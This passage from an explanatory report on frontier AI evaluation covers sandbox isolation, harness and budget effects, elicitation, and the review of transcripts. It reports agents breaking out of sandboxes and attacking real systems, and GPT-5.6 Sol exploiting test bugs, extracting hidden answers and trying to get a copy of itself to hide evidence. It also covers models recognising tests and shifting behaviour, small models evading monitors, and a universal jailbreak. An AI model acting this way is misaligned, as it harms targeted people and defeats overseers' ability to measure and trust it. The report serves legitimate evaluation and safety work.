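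The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the cases a problem in the evaluation supply chain, which fits the evidence that one fault affected four developers' models. A contractor that serves several developers can spread a mistake among them, but it can also fix it for all of them at once. Anthropic's new practices give the contractor much of the daily work, but the developer still has to check that it gets done. Martin noted that questions of legal liability and disclosure remained unanswered.

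### What isolation can and can't do

Better isolation takes time that evaluators often lack. They can build and check most of a sandbox before a model arrives, but Anthropic's practices also require the model under test to look for weaknesses in it, which can start only once the evaluator has access to the model. An evaluator with one week of access would lose testing time to this search. OpenAI said its wider response, which included pausing some training, took substantial engineering work and came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Monitors can also stop legitimate runs, especially in hacking tests, where the agent is supposed to look for weaknesses.

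Some experts doubt that anyone can contain the most capable models. Katie Moussouris, the head of a computer security company, told The Indian Express that "we don't know how to contain it, let alone how to safely test it". OpenAI's experience supports her view, because the company had tested its sandbox and the agents still found flaws that nobody knew about. The other incidents are much weaker evidence. Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. UK AISI had left it on deliberately and saw no agent try to break out of its sandbox. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. Ordinary care could therefore have prevented most of the cases, though not necessarily OpenAI's.

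For cases like OpenAI's, evaluators need other defences in case the sandbox fails. OpenAI found that agents on ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and harness. Even so, this may not be enough for a long test. If agents had attacked in one run out of ten, a hundredfold reduction would bring the rate down to one in 1,000, and a test of 1,000 runs would still have about a 63% chance of at least one attack. With the extra protection, the test also no longer measures the model without its safeguards.

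Monitors can fail too. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, the ones that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation as true.

Anthropic had at first accepted much the same explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September it withdrew its claims about what the models had believed. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model that had stopped by itself in July went on attacking in most replays. The correction is more convincing than the first account because it made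 Anthropic's models look worse.

The same model did badly in later studies of the UK AISI incident. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the institute and Anthropic published their findings on 23 October. Anthropic replayed the run from one point and found that Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Evaluators can't know in advance whether a model will behave this way, so they have to build the sandbox as if it will.

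## Choosing the tools, prompts and budget the model is given

Once the sandbox is ready, the evaluator has to decide on the model's setup, including the wording of the task, the tools, how the harness handles a long run, and how many tokens the model may use. These choices can change a result so much that a score describes the model and its setup together. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from a public leaderboard for agents and concluded that, in some cases, asking which harness an agent uses makes nearly as much sense as asking which model it uses.

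### Small changes in format

Even on a multiple-choice test, a model's score depends on the setup. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used test that covers 57 subjects from mathematics to law. In 2023 Anthropic reported that changing the answer labels from (A) to (1), changing the brackets or adding a space before the answer could move a model's accuracy on MMLU by about 5%, though none of these changes affects what the model knows. Some developers also showed the model solved examples first or let it reason before answering. Both methods were known to raise scores, so two companies' MMLU results weren't necessarily comparable.

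Using the same prompts for every model can still distort a comparison. Anthropic had trained Claude to expect labels showing which words came from the human and which from the assistant, and Claude sometimes answered oddly without them. Stanford's HELM project left the labels out so that it could prompt all models in the same way, which Anthropic said gave a misleading impression of Claude. Anthropic had an interest in a better score, but HELM did test Claude under conditions that Anthropic would never have used. If HELM had instead used each developer's preferred format, some of the differences between models might have come from how well each company wrote prompts.

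### Memory, tools and retries

Evaluators have many more choices to make when they test agents. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run produces more than that. The harness can then delete the oldest messages or use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction. OpenAI adds that a harness that saves its state and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler harness.

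*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The simplest harness, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third has the model write a full plan before it starts. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only about six.

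Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from the more structured harnesses on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness. The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault, and counting those as wrong answers halves it to 14 points. The ReAct agent also had a different web tool from the others, which may explain some of the difference.

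METR found much smaller effects when it compared its own general-purpose harnesses with the developers' coding products. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a staff member ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then repeatedly drew random samples from the results to see whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat METR's ReAct harness in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe, METR's other main harness, in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

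The transcripts suggest why the specialised products didn't do better. People usually work alongside Claude Code and Codex, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. METR also acknowledged that its versions of the two products were unpolished. Harnesses that handle a task sensibly may therefore give similar scores, while one that loses important information can lower the score a lot.

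### How large a budget to allow

Every agent test needs a limit on tokens, steps, time or money, because otherwise a failing agent could go on forever. The result can depend on that limit. OpenAI notes in its guide that in a UK AISI test on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the test did not show the most the models could do.

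For a long time, giving agents a larger budget mostly prolonged their failed attempts, because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that this changed around November 2025. Newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

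The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of roughly 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, so 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $5,000 for one model.

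Larger budgets help much less on some other kinds of test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study, tested six models well beyond the usual limits:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget per attempt (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
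| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already generous. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models. METR's result for Claude Code is consistent with the software rows, since giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon.

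McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and gave credit if any of them was right. In one version, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other it didn't. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Scores with feedback are realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see at once whether an attack has worked, but not for medical questions, where a patient can't tell which of several answers is right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the version without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

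The way an evaluator divides a budget also affects scores. Ten short attempts at a HealthBench question produced at least one good answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for one long attempt with the same total budget. On FrontierMath, ten short attempts improved results by only three points on average, and some of the newest models did worse with them.

Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, especially on harder tasks. Suppose an old and a new model both score 20% with 1 million tokens, but with 10 million the old one reaches 25% and the new one 50%. An evaluator who tested both only at the smaller budget would report no progress. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a curve of scores across a wide range of budgets.

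An evaluator who can't afford to measure the whole curve could pick a budget using cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is very high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. UK AISI suggests looking for the lowest point.

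Choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success suits a buyer who wants value for money better than an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities. Suppose attempts cost $2 on average at a medium budget and succeed 20% of the time, while attempts at a large budget cost $10 and succeed 30% of the time. Each success then costs $10 at the medium budget and about $33 at the large one. An evaluator using this method would choose the medium budget and miss some of what the model can do, even though a well-funded criminal wouldn't mind paying $33 per success.

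### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's guide for outside evaluators starts from what the evaluator wants to show, because no single setup suits every purpose. It distinguishes three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Setup it needs | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the model can do this kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, the effort and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for such a user |
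| Controlled comparison: one model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared conditions and their known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand a certain kind of attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question, within a stated budget | Which safeguards were on, how the attack worked and how much effort it took |

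Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. If the score is still rising after an evaluator has done as much elicitation as is practical, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a lower bound. METR's time horizons are a controlled comparison because they use a shared set of tasks and a few reusable harnesses. When METR changed its tasks and software, it retested models to keep the numbers comparable.

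Safeguard tests need a strong harness as well. In tests of GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on all the harmful cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that applied the method automatically throughout a long task. Someone who tried only simple prompts might have concluded that the safeguards worked. But if the worry is a lone amateur, testing with an attack that takes a large team and budget would overstate the danger.

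OpenAI left tests of misaligned behaviour out of this scheme because the harness's effect on them still needs research. In OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, for example, agents were far less likely to attack infrastructure when given ChatGPT's instructions and harness.

### One model with two defensible scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, uses a plain harness so that it can compare models from different companies.

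In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems its staff found in the test harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When the staff kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old moves, as OpenAI does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

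When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on a set of games that isn't public. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

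| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Both best scores are defensible. The 62.7% is the right number for comparing Astra with other companies' models in the Standard harness. The 99.9% shows Astra's capability under strong elicitation, with the memory features its developer built for it. That setup was also cheaper, because an agent that remembers its plans wastes less effort.

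Scores from the two harnesses are not directly comparable. Many people nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the site's own launch coverage had done the same. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still an enormous rise, but it leaves much more room for improvement than 99.9% suggests.

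### Too little effort and too much tuning

Besides choosing the tools and budget, evaluators can improve a model's performance by writing better prompts, changing its settings, fine-tuning it, or sampling several answers and picking the best. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that such techniques can improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times more computing power, so an evaluator who skips them may miss much of what a model can do. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. If a company had set its danger threshold at 50%, the model would have crossed it only with the additional elicitation.

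Good elicitation takes skilled people's time, and evaluators rarely have enough to treat every model equally. Starace reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and did less for the others. UK AISI listed how much effort to spend on each model as an open question. Uneven effort can make the model that got more attention look better than the others, but a new and unfamiliar model may perform far below its best if it gets only the same effort as the rest.

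Tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model solves half of all tasks of a certain kind, whatever prompt it gets. An evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks and keeps the best one. The best of the 20 will typically score about 63% through luck alone, but the model would still solve only about half of any new tasks with that prompt. The inflation can be worse if the evaluator reads the failures and adds hints to the prompt that help only with those tasks.

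The remedy is to tune on a separate set of tasks, like METR's dev set. METR (2024) recommended that other evaluators do the same, then run the test tasks with a set token budget. UK AISI's protocol adds a baseline to measure improvements against, a small pilot study, and a record of the techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't try them again. Under the protocol, evaluators also consider whose abilities the test should imitate, because a beginner with a chat window can't get as much out of a model as a well-funded group running several agents at once.

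### The international network's procedure

In July 2026 government bodies from several countries published joint advice on these steps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests. The network has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union. In the order an evaluator would follow them, its elicitation steps are:

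1. Decide what the test should show. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
2. Split the questions into three sets with no overlap: an exploratory set of about two to five, a tuning set of 70–80% and an evaluation set of 20–30%.
3. Use the exploratory set to read the model's answers by hand, and check that the results roughly match published scores. A large difference may mean that the company running the model has configured it badly.
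4. Use the tuning set to improve the instructions, the formatting and settings such as reasoning effort. Record what changed each time, why, and how it affected the results, including the versions that were dropped.
5. Write down the final settings, the company that served the model, and whether its safeguards were on. Different companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or in a compressed form that performs worse.
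6. Run the evaluation set only once tuning is complete, with several attempts per question, and report that result.

The network calls tuning without separate data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Its percentages for dividing up the questions are only a rule of thumb, because the number of questions in each set is what matters. On a 100-question benchmark, they leave only 20 to 30 questions for the final score, so each question counts for three to five percentage points and luck has a large effect on the result.

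The document doesn't cover tests of agents, although the network says that many of its practices apply to them. Tuning is much more expensive for agents. At UK AISI's average of $10 per run, trying 20 versions of a harness once on each of 70 tasks would cost about $14,000 before the real test began. The network acknowledges that small evaluators will have to set priorities, but doesn't say which steps should come first.

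### The developer's harness or the evaluator's

Developers know best how to get strong performance from their models, and customers often use the developer's harness. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline in its Codex harness. This protects against faulty setups like the one that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

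But the developer gains from a high score on a test of general ability and may gain from a low score on a test of dangerous ability, so its advice could be less thorough for the second kind of test. An evaluator who relies on that advice alone might not notice. A developer's harness may also hide part of a run from the evaluator. In the Provider Adapter runs, for example, ARC Prize couldn't see the reasoning that Astra carried from one step to the next.

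A harness fixed by the evaluator makes models easier to compare and results easier to inspect, but it can favour some models without anyone intending it. METR's early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in the ReAct harness and GPT-5 in Triframe. If METR had used only one harness, it would probably have underestimated one of the models. OpenAI suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents because its code is public. However, OpenAI built Codex for its own models, so a rival could reasonably object to having its models compared in it.

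As a compromise, METR keeps a small set of general harnesses and occasionally checks them against the developers' products. ARC Prize has decided to publish scores from both of its harnesses, clearly labelled. Publishing both is more informative, but few evaluators could afford to do so in full. By ARC Prize's figures, testing Astra in both harnesses at all six levels of reasoning effort cost about $358,000.

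## Checking whether a score means what it seems to

A finished test produces a score and a large set of transcripts. The score can mislead even when the software, tasks and harness all worked, because the model may have earned credit without doing the work or performed below its ability. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue that evaluators must examine an agent's whole run as well as its outcome, since an agent with tools has many ways to take a shortcut.

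### What reviewers look for

In its guide for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to check samples for known problems every time they run an assessment. Apart from faulty tasks, reviewers mainly look for these:

| Problem | Effect on the score | How reviewers find it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Raises it | Implausibly good results, or commands that open scoring code and hidden files | Shortcuts that look like ordinary work |
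| Refusals | Lower it | Refusal phrases and blocked or empty replies | Vague answers from a model that knows more |
| Contamination | Raises it | Asking the model for details of a task before it starts, and checking which web pages it opened | Solutions that the model remembers but doesn't recite |
| Evaluation awareness | Can move it either way | Reasoning that mentions a test | Recognition that the model doesn't write down |
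| Sandbagging | Lowers it | Giving the model a reason to do badly and comparing its scores with and without that reason | Underperformance that is the same in both conditions |

Refusals are the easiest problem to find, but they are still awkward to score. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about dangerous chemistry, refuses 30 and answers 42 correctly. Its score is 42% if refusals count as failures and 60% if the evaluator drops them. Neither figure shows what the model knows, because it probably refused the most dangerous questions, which matter most. An evaluator with a helpful-only version of the model can ask those questions again. OpenAI wants evaluators without one to report how many samples refusals affected.

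To limit contamination, OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks. It also suggests testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task that it hasn't yet been shown in the test, as its own staff did with SWE-bench Verified. A model that can do this has almost certainly seen the task before, but failure is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the model may still have learned something from the solution.

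A model can also pass a test fairly with work that people wouldn't accept. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench Verified would reject roughly half of the recent AI solutions that passed its tests. The scores accurately measured how often the code passed, but a reader who took them as the share of real problems an agent can solve without further help would overestimate the agent. Only someone who knows the project can tell which solutions are good enough.

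### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In a June 2025 post, METR described clear cases of cheating, in which models tried to get impossibly high scores on its tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's raw success rate would have given it a time horizon of about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating. Without those, the estimate fell to about six hours.

The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by this model on its ReAct harness than by any other public model it had tested. It counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

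The second part of METR's definition depends on what the instructions disallow, so vague instructions can make it hard to tell whether a model cheated. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the task's wording affect how often models cheat. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, just as a score does.

METR then had to decide how to treat the runs in which the model cheated. Suppose the model makes six attempts at a 16-hour task, cheats in five and fails without cheating in one. METR's standard method is to mark the cheating attempts as failures, which gives no successes in six attempts. Counting them as successes gives five in six. Discarding them leaves a single failed attempt, and if the model had cheated all six times, there would be no result for that task.

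The three methods gave very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two columns of the table show how often a model with each time horizon would succeed on a short and a long task, calculated from the simple curve in the first section with b set to 1. METR's own fitted curves would give somewhat different percentages.

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 16-hour task |
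|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 92% | 41% |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 99% | 82% |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Over 99% | Over 94% |

The last two columns also show why discarding runs makes the estimate so much less certain. A model with any of these time horizons would pass nearly all the short tasks, so results on those tasks do little to show which horizon is right. The long tasks separate the horizons clearly, but METR has very few of them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks, so the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time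 work.

Each way of handling cheating also has its own bias. Discarding the cheating attempts may make the estimate too high, because a model may cheat mostly when honest work is getting it nowhere, which would leave only the attempts that were going well. Marking them all as failures may make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. The resulting 11.3 hours still isn't a guaranteed minimum, since any cheating that reviewers missed would have raised it. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets credit, honestly or not. That includes skill at finding weaknesses in software, which is a real ability but not one the tasks were meant to measure.

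METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the standard figure, taken at face value, would have put OpenAI's newest model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The highest figure amounts to nearly seven working weeks. The choice had changed the estimate by a factor of about two for GPT-5.4, and changed it by a factor of more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

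METR's measurements were already getting less precise before this. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Lee noted that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimates for the strongest models already depended on results from a few long tasks, so cheating on those tasks was enough to make the GPT-5.6 Sol estimate useless.

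### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Cheating usually shows up in the transcript because the model has to do something, such as open a file it shouldn't. Deliberately doing badly may leave no such trace, so Apollo Research tests for it by giving models a reason to do badly and checking whether they do.

eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* (2025) describes an early version of a test in which Apollo let Claude 3.7 Sonnet find out that a high score would lead to "unlearning", the removal of some of its knowledge. In one variant, the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 33% of runs. In one run, the model prepared several wrong answers to a biology test, then reasoned that this was probably a test of ethics and that it should answer correctly. A reviewer who saw only the final answers would have found nothing wrong. The reasoning suggests that the model answered honestly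 because it had recognised the test, so the run is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

Apollo ran a similar test on GPT-5.5 in 2026, with a scenario in which high scores might trigger unlearning or block the model's release. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a related task about strategic deception, so its behaviour gave almost no sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples with the threat, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition.

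The most reassuring part of the result is that the model also answered correctly in the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness. The 0% rate of such signs in the comparison condition suggests that something in the threatening scenario gave the test away. Apollo's result therefore supports only the conclusion that GPT-5.5 didn't underperform when this scenario gave it a reason to. It doesn't show how the model would act if it believed the threat was real, or whether it would underperform for a reason that Apollo didn't include. The model may also have recognised the test in the other 48% of samples, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

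The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without saying so. METR saw "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own tasks, which makes the first explanation less likely.

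Training might also change how much of a model's thinking appears in its written reasoning. In an experiment summarised in METR's *Notes*, researchers gave four models a small amount of training in following instructions about how to write their reasoning. The models' ability to control their reasoning on unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8% on average. That is still low, so written reasoning remains useful evidence for now, but ordinary-looking training tripled the figure. The alternative is to look inside the model, which needs white-box access that few outsiders get.

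Anthropic has access to its own models' internal signals. When its staff suppressed the signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained only part of the model's improvement.

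### When awareness makes a model look worse

In a study published on 3 November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry instead that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested.

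The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6–23.5% of the real ones. The kind of test they thought it was mattered more. Attempts succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, but 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, which means ignoring malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

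The researchers cautioned that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models are a small sample. OpenAI also benefits from a finding that its models behave better in real use than in tests. The company adds in its December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore rank the models, even though it gave the wrong figure for each model's rate of misbehaviour.

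A 2025 study by researchers from Apollo and a training programme called MATS measured how well nine models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts split evenly between the two. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that, on transcripts of agents at work, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 and two human reviewers scored 0.996, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The agent tests were therefore easy for both people and models to recognise, and a more careful test designer could make them less obvious. All the models also guessed "test" too often, so a model may mention testing without having noticed any real sign of it.

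In November 2026 METR staff published a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Using AI agents as investigators, they found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises only the alignment tests could behave well in those and perform normally in the capability tests, so the evaluator would have no unusually low capability score as a warning.

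Developers are trying to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI has a new model continue anonymised conversations from real use, while another model imitates the software tools' responses. These imitations can contain inconsistencies, and OpenAI says newer models are better at noticing them, so a scenario that seemed real to one model may not convince a later one. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe.

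### Review by people and by AI

METR's usual evaluation produces about 1,000 transcripts, some of them very long. At 30 minutes each, reading them all would take one reviewer 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, while the whole evaluation typically takes one to two weeks. METR therefore uses AI monitors and keyword searches to choose which transcripts reviewers read. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that its staff had improved the monitors that catch cheating and deliberate underperformance.

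Suppose the model cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs, and such a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It flags 45 cheating runs and about 48 honest ones, so people have to read about 93 transcripts instead of 1,000. They can correct the false alarms, but they won't see the five cheating runs that the monitor missed. If they also read 50 random transcripts from the unflagged runs, they have only about a one in four chance of finding any of the five. Five missed runs matter little if they are spread over short tasks, but they could change the result if they are all attempts at the longest tasks.

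A published score can also change when a better monitor finds cheating that the first check missed. In February 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% because an improved detection system had flagged three more cases.

Evaluators also use AI models to grade open-ended answers, and they have to calibrate these graders against experts. Usually, experts and the AI grader mark the same sample of answers separately. Evaluators then compare the marks, rewrite the grading instructions where the marks differ, and repeat the comparison on new answers. In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic also advises letting the grader answer "unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

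Simple agreement with experts can be a misleading measure of a grader. Suppose experts pass 180 of 200 answers. A grader that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but catches none of the 20 bad answers. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance). Here the expected agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely a grader can be expected to match them.

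AI reviewers also have weaknesses. METR's *Notes* include a 2025 experiment in which small models learned to evade larger monitors, though harder hidden tasks were easier to detect. METR's *Updates* describe two 2026 exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and, with a Redwood Research employee, inside OpenAI. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities. Those systems monitor agents at work, but AI reviewers of test transcripts use similar methods.

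Reviewers also need complete transcripts. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR has since argued that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as critical security systems. Chen and colleagues add that the AI tools evaluators use for review need evaluating themselves, which creates more work for evaluators, though the tools were supposed to reduce it.

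### When the main test gives no usable answer

After rejecting its own numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Although ruling out full automation takes less precision than estimating a time horizon, the trend is weak evidence about a single model. It can show what to expect, but evaluators test a new model partly to find out whether it departs from the trend.

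Another option is a measure without a maximum score. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

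METR's checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. An evaluator can check such a result by rerunning the training, which is harder to game than a hidden test. But the trial covers only one kind of work, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

METR used a constrained version of the speedrun as one of five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days and focused on long, difficult tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it. METR made no claim about the model's alignment and did not try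 to verify that Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It described the findings from external testing as consistent with this, which is a modest claim because METR's evaluation wasn't designed to check the threshold.

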